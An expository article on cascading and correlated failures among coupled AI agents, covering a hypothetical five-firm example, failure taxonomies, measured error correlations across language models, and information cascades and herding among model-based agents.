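# Cascading failures among coupled learning systems

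## What a cascade between learning systems is

A cascading failure among coupled learning systems is a chain of errors in which one system's mistake leads another system to make a mistake, which may in turn mislead a third. The systems can belong to different firms and do unrelated work. The subject has become more important with the spread of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a firm or a person with little supervision. Most are now built on large language models. These agents read one another's messages and trade with one another, and many of them run on the same few models. Systems with a common origin can go wrong at the same time without any contact, which looks like a cascade from outside.

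A learning system is any system whose behaviour has been shaped by data or feedback, whether or not it still learns once in use. A credit-scoring model frozen two years ago therefore counts. A deployment is one running use of such a system, with its own operator, task and data. A faulty pattern is a learned rule, belief or goal that gives wrong results in some of the situations where a system applies it. Testing can miss it because it may give right results in most other situations. Coupling is any link through which one system's behaviour changes what another does or learns, such as a message between them or a log file from one that ends up in the other's training set.

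Failures are correlated when systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two agents each get 2% of their cases wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases, or one in 2,500. If both are wrong on 1% of cases, they fail together 25 times as often as they would by chance. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, a guide to the safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, similarly defines dependent failures as those whose combined probability is not the simple product of their separate probabilities. Correlation alone does not show why systems fail together. In a common-cause failure, something the systems share produces all the errors, and nothing spreads between them. They may share a base model, which is a general-purpose model from which developers build more specialised systems.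 Separately built models also err together, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between them on forecasting questions. In a cascade, one system's failure causes the next one's.

A chain of failures that stops after two firms and does little harm is still a cascade. Some sources set criteria based on the scale of the harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes amplification in its definition, so the harm must exceed anything a single agent could cause. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, reserve the financial term "systemic risk" for harm that can reach a large part of society.

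### Five firms and a bad lesson

Five hypothetical firms each use one agent. A manufacturer's agent buys parts, a lender's agent decides on credit, a carrier's agent arranges freight, an insurer's agent handles claims and an advertising agency's agent places advertisements. For its first few months, the manufacturer's agent deals mostly with established wholesalers. The best-run wholesalers answer enquiries within minutes and deliver on time. The agent receives a better score for every punctual delivery, so it comes to treat a fast reply as proof of reliability. This rule works among those wholesalers but fails when a supplier with no stock installs software that answers every enquiry in two seconds.

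*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) measured a similar effect in a simulated market where AI assistants bought from AI-run businesses. The first business to respond had a 10- to 30-fold advantage, while second and third proposals often won between 0 and 7% of the time. Every model tested showed the effect. The match with the purchasing agent is imperfect, since the assistants seem to have taken the first acceptable offer without treating speed as evidence of anything, and they showed the bias without having learned it from rewards on the job. Still, *PriceBench* (2026), a test of what booking agents prefer, counts a model's preferences as identifiable only if the model overcomes this effect.

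The purchasing agent's error can spread to other agents in several ways. The freight agent may notice that orders keep going to quick repliers and begin to favour them when it assigns trucks. The purchasing agent may tell the lender in a message that a supplier is dependable because it answers in seconds, and the credit agent may adopt that judgement. If the insurer trains its claims agent on purchasing logs in which every quick supplier is labelled "reliable", the claims agent can learn the error from the data. The error can also spread through prices, without any words or records. A flood of orders lets quick repliers charge more, and the advertising agent, which treats a high price as a sign of quality, promotes them. Finally, the error can spread through a task market, where agents post goals or tasks and other agents bid to carry them out. The purchasing agent can post the goal of finding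 suppliers who reply within ten seconds, and whichever agent wins the job then pursues that goal.

In a cascade, one failure causes another, but the two need not be alike. In the price case, the advertising agent never adopts the rule about replies. It errs by applying its own rule to figures that the purchasing agent has distorted. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes a closely related failure called "accidental steering", in which several agents alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and a relationship that an agent had learned ceases to hold. Suppose the credit agent had learned, correctly on older data, that firms with rising orders repay their loans. Once the purchasing agent directs many orders to firms that reply quickly, rising orders no longer indicate health, and the credit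 agent's rule becomes faulty even though no agent has copied another.

### The cut-off test

In a cascade, the second system would not have failed if someone had disconnected the first beforehand, because the failure came across the link between them. If the second system would have failed anyway, the case is a common-cause failure or a coincidence.

Designers of safety-critical chips use a similar idea. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs*, element B is free of interference from element A if no failure of A can cause B to fail. The two are independent only if neither can interfere with the other and they have no common root cause of failure. A may be able to interfere with B even if B cannot interfere with A. The engineers have the advantage of a defined boundary, since the vehicle standard quoted in Haworth's *A question about ISO26262*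 (2017) limits a cascading failure to elements of the same "item", which is roughly one system in one vehicle. The five firms share no such item, and nobody has a drawing of how their agents connect, so anyone applying the test to them has to find the links first.

In a clear case of a cascade, the credit agent runs on a different base model from the purchasing agent and normally decides based on a supplier's accounts. It receives the note describing a supplier as dependable and approves a loan, and the supplier defaults. Without the note, the agent would have refused the loan based on the accounts.

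A simple common-cause failure can produce much the same losses as a cascade. The freight agent hires trucks through an online exchange and has never interacted with the purchasing agent, but both run on the same base model, which inclines every agent built on it to take the first offer. Both firms end up with bad contractors in the same week. If the manufacturer had switched its agent off a year earlier, the freight agent would still have hired the same trucks.

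Now suppose that the insurer's claims agent shares the purchasing agent's base model, and that the model is slightly inclined to trust speed. This inclination alone is too weak to stop the claims agent from asking for documents. But when the purchasing agent's note arrives with its reasoning about quick replies, the claims agent accepts the argument and doesn't ask for them, whereas an agent on another model still would have. The four possible combinations have the following outcomes.

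| Link to the purchasing agent | Claims agent's base model | Claims agent's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Shared | Wrong |
| Cut | Shared | Right |
| Open | Different | Right |
| Cut | Different | Right |

This case is a cascade by the test, because cutting the link prevents the failure. A different base model would also have prevented it, because the shared model makes the claims agent likely to accept the first error, though it doesn't produce the second error itself. An investigator who only classifies the case as a cascade will overlook changing the base model as a repair.

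Tests on real agents seldom give such clean results, because the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next, so the test has to compare failure rates. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the second system fails with the link open, and *q* the share with the link cut. If *p* is 30% and *q* is 12%, the link accounts for 18 percentage points, or (*p* − *q*)/*p* = 60% of the failures. This calculation assumes that cutting the link does no harm itself, which is often false. For example, a freight agent that is cut off from the purchasing agent also loses its delivery addresses. A fairer comparison leaves the link open and replaces the faulty message with the one a properly working purchasing agent would have sent.

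The test can also mislead when either of two causes would have been sufficient alone. If the credit agent acted on the bad note but would have made the same error without it, cutting the link changes nothing, and the test misses a transmission that took place. Overlapping faults are not rare. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a preprint, traced 95 failed runs of agent systems from the visible symptom back to its origin, a median of five recorded steps earlier. In 26 of the runs, a second, causally independent fault also reached the failure. Those runs took place inside systems working on one task, with records to follow. Tracing would presumably be harder across five firms that keep separate logs.

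### What learning adds

Cascades are much older than learning systems. When a power line trips, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and trip in turn. When a bank defaults, its lenders take losses that may make them default too. These cascades spread a load or a loss. Once engineers have restored the lines, the grid has not learned a new rule from the event. Banking is a partial exception, because bankers do learn.

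A rule can spread from one learning system to another and remain in use after the event that started it has passed. The manufacturer may notice in March that the supplier's shelves are empty and correct its purchasing agent the same day. But if the insurer trained its claims agent on the February logs, that agent will still trust speed in April, on claims unrelated to the supplier.

Experiments on agents that keep a memory of past runs show the mechanism on a small scale. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that an agent that imitates similar past runs will also imitate a bad one, and that if it then stores the result, the error can reach later tasks. When the experimenters added noise to the initial memory of AgentDriver, a language-model agent for driving, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even with the memory held fixed. *More Memory, Worse Agents*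 (2026), a preprint, divides this process into error propagation, in which an existing error affects behaviour, and then error reproduction, in which that behaviour feeds into a new general lesson that the agent also stores. Deleting the original record may then no longer be enough. Both papers study agents that learn from their own past, so although they make it plausible that a pattern adopted from another firm's agent would persist, they do not demonstrate the transfer itself.

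The date of the cut also matters because the pattern persists. If the manufacturer disconnects its purchasing agent in March, after the insurer's training run, the claims agent will keep failing, and an observer may wrongly conclude that the two failures were unrelated. The imagined cut has to come before the pattern spread to the claims agent. This problem doesn't arise in learning systems with fixed parameters and no memory, because they retain nothing from a bad message once the task is over. A cascade among such systems resembles one in a power grid.

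### How two taxonomies divide the field

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, begins with three failure modes that depend on the agents' objectives. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where they ought to compete, as in a market. The purchasing agent's error fits none of these well, because the agents in the example are not in conflict and no two of them are attempting a joint plan. The report allows for this in a footnote, which mentions risks that come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their objectives.

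The error fits better among their seven risk factors, which they treat as largely independent of incentives: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group possesses) and multi-agent security. Under network effects they discuss both error propagation and "homogeneity and correlated failures", so cascades and common-cause failures share a heading. They put cascading security failures under multi-agent security, and the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" under destabilising dynamics. They note that such instability can arise when agents with similar strategies act on the same signals, which is also a form of homogeneity. They say the factors are not necessarily exhaustive or mutually exclusive.

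A small experiment of theirs shows how hard the entries are to tell apart. They had the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well it could still answer ten factual questions per article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The decline passes the cut-off test for a cascade because each rewrite started from the previous output. If the eighth rewrite had started from the original article, it would not have inherited the earlier losses. But the same model did all the rewriting, so the experiment cannot show whether eight different models would have lost the facts more slowly.

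*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, comes closer to the distinction. Its six failure modes include cascading reliability failures and monoculture collapse. A monoculture is a set of deployments that rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. In the report's hypothetical example of a cascade, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. In its hypothetical monoculture, five fraud-detection agents adapted from one base model all miss the same new scheme, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Under the cut-off test, only the first example is a cascade, because the procurement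 agent would have ordered the right amount if the forecast had been correct, whereas each fraud agent would have missed the scheme on its own.

The distinction is less clear in their other categories. Communication failures, in which agents misread or lose information, can cascade along a chain of messages. Conformity bias leads agents to reinforce one another's errors until a false consensus forms. Reid and colleagues contrast it with monoculture, which they trace to the system's specification rather than to interaction. Yet under monoculture they also cite work on debates between similar models, which tend to settle on the majority view, and they warn that adding identically configured agents can strengthen a shared misconception. Conversation then entrenches an error that came from the agents' common origin, much as in the case of the claims agent. The two remaining modes, deficient theory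 of mind (wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do) and mixed-motive dynamics, concern coordination and incentives more than the spread of an error.

The checks that Reid and colleagues recommend nearly carry out the cut-off test. To check for a monoculture, an organisation gives every agent the same test cases and sees whether they all fail on the same ones. To check for a cascade, it plants the single wrong figure in a simulation, sealed off from real operations, and adds up the resulting losses. The second check requires control over every agent in the chain, and Reid and colleagues restrict their report to systems that one organisation governs. The lender could test its own credit agent this way, but it cannot plant an error in the manufacturer's purchasing agent to see what reaches the lender.

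## Why separately built systems make the same mistake

A lender that cannot test the manufacturer's agent can still work out how often that agent and its own would err together if neither affected the other. Suppose each of the five firms' agents has a 2% chance of making a serious error on any given day. If the errors were independent, all five would err on the same day with probability 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. Now suppose a tenth of each agent's errors come from a fault in something all five share, such as a base model, and that this fault causes errors in all of them whenever it causes one. All five then err together on 0.1 × 2% = 0.2% of days, or about once in 500 days. That is more than 600,000 times as often as if the errors were independent, even though each agent's error rate is still 2%.

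Adding more agents hardly helps once a shared fault causes most of the joint failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the general formula. If a shared fault occurs with probability π, and each system otherwise fails independently with probability α₀, then all *m* systems fail together with probability π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ. This probability approaches π as *m* grows. A firm that ran fifty such agents on one decision, and needed only one of them to be right, would still fail once in 500 days, compared with once in 50 days for a single agent.

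### How many independent systems a group is worth

A manager who asks several agents for a number, say next month's freight price, usually averages the answers and hopes that the errors cancel. Let each of *N* errors have mean zero and variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

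[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

As the manager adds agents, the first term shrinks, but the second stays the same because it does not contain *N*. With ρ = 0.5, the average therefore always keeps at least half the variance of a single answer. Chen calls this floor classical, and investors know it as the market risk that remains however many different stocks they hold.

The effective number of independent systems, *n*, is the number of independent systems whose average would have the same variance as the average of the *N* correlated ones. Setting σ²/*n* equal to the expression above gives *n* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, ten systems are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. With ρ = 0.1, ten systems are equivalent to 5.3.

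The formula covers only the spread of the errors. If every agent guesses 10% too high, the average is also 10% too high, even when ρ is zero. The effective number also does not measure how often all the systems fail at once. In the example of the shared fault, the correlation between any two agents' errors is only about 0.1, so the five count as 3.6 independent agents. But three independent agents would all err on the same day only once in 125,000 days, while these five do so once in 500 days. Chen proves that, in general, the correlations between pairs of three or more systems do not determine how often all of them fail.

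### Inputs that are hard for every system

Systems can fail together without sharing any component. In the 1980s, some engineers of critical software hoped to make it more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote on the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee's NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) analysed what happens when the versions err on the same inputs.

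Their model gives each input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on it. In the journal version, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) call this function the "intensity of coincident errors". The teams never talk, so on any one input two programs fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

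Let θ be the probability that a separately written program fails on a given input. Two such programs both fail on a randomly chosen input with probability E[θ²], which equals (E[θ])² plus the variance of θ. Independence would predict only (E[θ])². Since a variance is never negative, the two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and more often whenever some inputs are harder than others. An experiment with 27 independently written versions of one program also found more joint failures than independence predicted.

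Suppose the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a program fails on it, is 0.2 for a tenth of inputs and zero for the rest. Each program fails on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.4%, ten times the 0.04% expected if their failures were independent. The table compares this case with the shared fault.

| How the failures arise | One system fails | Two fail together | Five fail together |
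|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 310 million |
| A tenth of them from a shared fault | 1 in 50 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 500 |
| Difficulty 0.2 on a tenth of inputs | 1 in 50 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 31,000 |

Pairs fail together more often under uneven difficulty than under the shared fault, but groups of five fail together much less often. Each program has an 80% chance of being right on a hard input, so each added program makes it less likely that all of them fail, and ten would all fail on only about one in 98 million inputs. The shared fault fits the same model if the difficulty is 1, meaning that every program fails, on 0.2% of inputs. The risk that a large group fails together therefore depends mainly on whether there are inputs on which nearly every system that anyone could add would fail.

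For purchasing agents, a supplier that replies instantly but has no stock may be such an input. Two firms could use agents from rival developers that share no code, and both agents could still order from that supplier if neither checks anything beyond its reply to an enquiry. A later paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extends the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and joint failures become rarer when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another.

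### How often language models agree on a wrong answer

Two accurate models give the same answer to most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used data from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices, and every pair exceeded the random rate.

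Common origin explains part of the agreement between models. On the Hugging Face questions, pairs agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they shared a developer and 7.6 points more often if they shared an architecture. Accuracy also mattered, especially on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. A shared developer added only 2 points there. A firm that buys the best model from each of several developers therefore gets models that are less independent than their different developers suggest.

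Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that such errors look like successful corroboration to whoever oversees the agents. If two models each miss 20% of four-option questions, and their errors are independent and random, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one 1.3% of the time, so only 2% of their agreements are wrong. If they instead both miss the same question 12% of the time and, as on Helm, choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 9% of their agreements are wrong. That is still better than the 20% error rate of one model alone, but much worse than the 2% a user would expect from independent errors.

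Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. They then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. The comparison overstates the harm from shared error, because 20 firms with perfect judgement and the same job to fill would all reject the same three quarters.

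Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, which they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew it from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65.3%, of them. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A CAPA of zero means that two models agree only as often as their accuracy implies.

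Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, including in all 14 subjects of one of their two tests. The rise was steeper among models further trained to follow instructions. Similarity between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from different developers, rose from a CAPA of 0.04 before that training to 0.17 after it. Goel and colleagues suspect that developers use similar instruction data, which would make the data a shared component that buyers can't identify from product names.

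*The Oracle's Fingerprint* offers some evidence on whether models err in the same direction when they estimate a quantity, which multiple-choice tests cannot show. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probability forecasts for 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. All three also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts does not remove this shared bias. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but leaving out the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right changed the mean correlation only to 0.78.

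Even so, the correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models misjudge events in the same way. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If two forecasters both give 30% to an event that then happens, both are off by 0.7, even if 30% was the best possible estimate. Chance therefore makes any two forecasters' errors correlate. Chance probably does not explain the whole correlation, because the site's human crowd had about half the models' mean squared error (0.084 against 0.161 to 0.183). However, people on the site could also follow the news.

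The models may have learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT appeared, the human crowd's biases across five subject areas already resembled the models', with a correlation of 0.87. But five areas is a small sample, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

### Measurements on newer models

The leaderboard models and the three forecasters are old by 2026 standards. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems with open-ended answers. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model was wrong on 16.4%. Always choosing the right model for each problem would therefore have avoided about two thirds of its errors, but no choice or vote among the 67 could have avoided the rest. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between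 pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.1%. The excess would be expected if a few problems had a difficulty close to 1, but errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

Chen also found that models are more likely to all fail a question when they must write their own answers. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science. When Chen removed the options from 79 of those questions, there were 10 that no model got right. When options are given, at least one model in a large group will usually guess correctly. Agents that buy parts or settle claims seldom choose from a list of answers, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often a whole group of them would fail.

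A random choice among wrong answers is also a poor baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounted for this in a comparison of 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how much wrong answers to each question cluster on the same option. Agreement on wrong answers still exceeded chance by about 0.14, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. However, the baseline uses each model's overall error rate and does not adjust for question difficulty, so two models that merely get the same hard questions wrong add to the excess.

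Averages also obscure differences between models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. The deviations of eight models correlated at 0.90 on average, but those of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the other eight. These two also deviated least, which does not fit the finding that better models are more alike. Small deviations leave less variation to correlate, so noise may partly explain the low correlations.

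*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives the most direct evidence of the variance floor in small models. It used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Across 15 models, the average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or at 0.64 to 0.67 when extreme cases were given less weight. By the formula above, the 15 models are equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.5 independent ones. Models of the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so simply requiring models from different families would have helped little. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average, so averaging them reduces the scatter but not the error the model shares with the others.

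### Whether difficulty explains the agreement away

If models fail together mainly because some questions are hard, much of this correlation may have nothing to do with the models' common origins. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this idea on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They fitted a standard statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the answerer's ability and the question's difficulty, and checked whether pairs of models still agreed more than it predicted. Most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

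Zinner's self-published study *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026) reports a similar result for 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between models was 0.498. After an adjustment for difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, and Zinner concludes that most of the joint failure was consistent with shared difficulty. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Only about 4% of the possible model pairs had enough questions in common to compare, and outsiders can't rerun the whole analysis from the raw answers with the published material.

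Goel and colleagues had reached the opposite view. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found nearly the same similarity at every level, with a slight increase on the hardest questions. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as difficulty. Jo and colleagues estimated a separate difficulty for each answer option. If every model chooses the same wrong option, their method can record that option as hard to reject and so treat the shared mistake as a property of the question. They prove that a sufficiently flexible adjustment can do this with any correlation. For example, if each question is labeled with the exact list of models that fail on it, no correlation between the models remains after accounting for the labels.

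The estimate of difficulty also depends on which models are included. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, models that each combine many decision trees, to predict people's incomes. The forests appeared independent when analysed by themselves, because the method treated any case that misled all of them as hard. The correlation appeared only when Jo and colleagues added other kinds of model that got some of those cases right. A near-zero correlation among similar language models could arise in the same way.

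Some evidence of a common origin survives these objections. All models on a leaderboard answer the same questions, so general difficulty alone cannot explain why pairs from one developer agree more than other pairs of similar accuracy. Tieman and Markou used a compression program to detect shared writing patterns in models' answers to open-ended prompts. Excess agreement on the benchmarks was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among the least similar. Zinner tested ten model services on 1,500 fresh questions and still found a small dependence between model families after the adjustment (0.068, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093). However, the groups of models that failed together in Zinner's data hardly corresponded to developers.

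Adjusting for difficulty explains much of the joint failure but does not reduce it. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two programs are independent once the input is fixed, so a perfect adjustment would leave a correlation of zero. Yet in the example with difficulty 0.2, those programs still fail together ten times as often as their separate failure rates imply. A lender whose credit agent and backup agent both approve a bad loan loses the same amount whether the agents share a flaw or the application was hard to judge.

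The right repair depends on the cause. If two agents share a flaw in their base model, replacing one of the models should help. If the case is hard for every language model, the firm needs a different kind of check. A supplier with no stock may fool every agent that reads its messages, but a person who visits the warehouse will see the empty shelves. Zinner predicted that giving models different sources of evidence would do more to stop them failing together than switching to another model service. Two tests showed the opposite, although each switch changed other things besides the developer.

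All these measurements come from giving every model the same questions, whereas the purchasing agent and the freight agent do different work. A high correlation on a benchmark means that both agents would probably fall for the same trick, but they fail together only if the trick appears in both jobs. A benchmark's design also determines how many hard questions it contains, whereas in a market dishonest suppliers can add more. If instant replies win orders and hard inputs grow from a tenth of all enquiries to half, every probability in the last row of the table becomes five times as large. Suppliers may also look for better tricks, and one that fools each agent nine times in ten, independently, would fool all five 59% of the time.

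## How a mistake spreads when systems watch or message each other

Benchmarks test each model separately, so no model sees another's answers. Deployed agents often see one another's orders or messages. An agent that uses this information will usually decide better than one that ignores it. But when every agent uses it, many agents in a row can repeat an early mistake even though each one reasons correctly.

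### The information cascade

Two 1992 papers explained how this happens: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. An information cascade is a series of decisions in which each decider copies the earlier decisions and ignores its own evidence. A simple version of the model has six premises.

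1. All deciders choose between the same two options, such as ordering from a supplier or not. One option is right for everybody, and at the outset both are equally likely to be the right one.
2. They decide one after another, once each.
3. Each has a private signal, which is a piece of evidence that nobody else sees. It is right more often than not, and the signals err independently.
4. Each sees what its predecessors chose, but not their signals or their reasons.
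5. Each picks the option that is more likely to be right given everything it knows, and assumes that its predecessors did the same.
6. Nobody learns whether a choice was right until all have decided.

Suppose each signal is right two times in three, and an agent follows its own signal when the evidence is tied. The first agent has only its own signal, so its choice reveals that signal to everyone. The second agent also follows its own signal, because the first agent's signal either agrees with it or creates a tie, so its choice reveals its signal too.

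Suppose the first two agents both ordered. Two favourable signals make it 80% likely that the supplier is sound. If the third agent's signal is unfavourable, the probability falls only to two thirds, so the third agent orders anyway. Because it would have ordered with either signal, its choice reveals nothing about the signal it received. The fourth agent and all later ones are therefore in the same position as the third.

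The first two agents are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the other 4/9 of cases they disagree, their signals cancel, and the next two agents are in the same position as the first two. The share of runs that settle on the wrong answer is therefore (1/9)/(1/9 + 4/9), or one in five. A cascade has begun by the tenth agent in 98% of runs, and on average 3.6 agents reveal their evidence before it begins.

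Voting uses the same evidence much better. If 100 agents each followed their own signal and the majority decided, the majority would be wrong in about 1 in 5,000 runs, and the vote would be tied about as often. The 100 agents in the line have as many signals but use almost none of them.

*Steering the Herd* (2025), which adds a planner who tries to influence the sequence, restates the general condition. Let *b* be the probability that an option is right given all earlier choices, and *q* the probability that the next agent's signal is right. The agent's choice reveals its signal only while *b* is between 1 − *q* and *q*. Outside that range, the agent ignores its signal and *b* stops changing. In the example, *b* stays at 80% however many agents join in, so an observer who sees 100 identical orders should be no more confident than after the first two. A cascade can end when an agent's signal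 is accurate enough to put *b* back inside the range. Someone who visits the warehouse and sees empty shelves has a signal that is right perhaps 99% of the time, which outweighs the 80%. Later agents will follow that evidence if they know how good it is.

### Which premises hold for AI agents

An online marketplace that displays order counts shows agents what others chose but not why. Agents that exchange messages can also share their reasons. If the purchasing agent writes that a supplier answered in two seconds and that nobody has checked its stock, the lender's agent can judge the evidence for itself. If the purchasing agent writes only that the supplier is dependable, the lender's agent, like the third agent in the line, sees a conclusion without the reasons for it.

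Sharing reasons can also make copying worse. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of models with 70 billion or more parameters agreed in over 99.9% of cases and corrected under 0.1% of errors. It attributes this to cascades, and expects more capable models to accelerate them because their explanations sound authoritative. Its working test for a cascade is whether earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence does. Copies of one model could meet that test without reading one another's answers, so the figures may partly reflect the models' similarity.

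The assumption that signals are independent is doubtful for the same reason. If the first two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 2/9 of cases and both are right in 5/9. When they agree, they are wrong 29% of the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent, so an agent that assumes independence will trust them too much.

How quickly agents learn outcomes depends on the work. A programming agent can run a test and find an error within seconds, which should end most cascades early. A lender may wait months to see a default, while other agents make thousands of decisions based on the same note. Unlike the deciders in the model, agents in a conversation can revise their choices, but this helps only if the conversation brings in new information.

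### Herding among language models

Experiments can test whether language models weigh others' choices as the model assumes. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. In the 2026 version, each agent saw 48 new song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents did this without any information about the others. Eight separate groups of 720 agents saw a running count of earlier recommendations, and eight more groups saw the songs ranked by that count.

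Every group in this experiment began with all counts at zero, so an early lead came from the agents' own choices, not from a planted error. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted the songs' later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models with the ranked list and for 12 of them with counts alone.

Hashemi and colleagues measured the departure from independent judgement as the sum over all songs of *p* log(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is a song's share of recommendations when counts are visible and *p*₀ is its share when they are not. The sum is zero if the shares match. The language models' average was nine times that of the people in Music Lab with counts alone, and four times with the ranked list. In 15 of 16 human groups, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. Among the language models, the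 change averaged close to zero with the ranked list.

The comparison with humans is loose because people listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Comparisons between models are more reliable. Models with higher scores on a general index of capability departed less from independent judgement (a rank correlation of −0.85 with the ranked list), and GPT-5 came close to the human value. The task also caused some of the herding, because an agent can't recommend a song it never opened, which leaves an overlooked song little chance to recover. When the agents could open 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased but did not disappear. Purchasing agents that shortlist suppliers by popularity would have the same limitation. The experiment shows that early choices change outcomes, but not how often those outcomes would be mistaken, because songs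 have no right answer.

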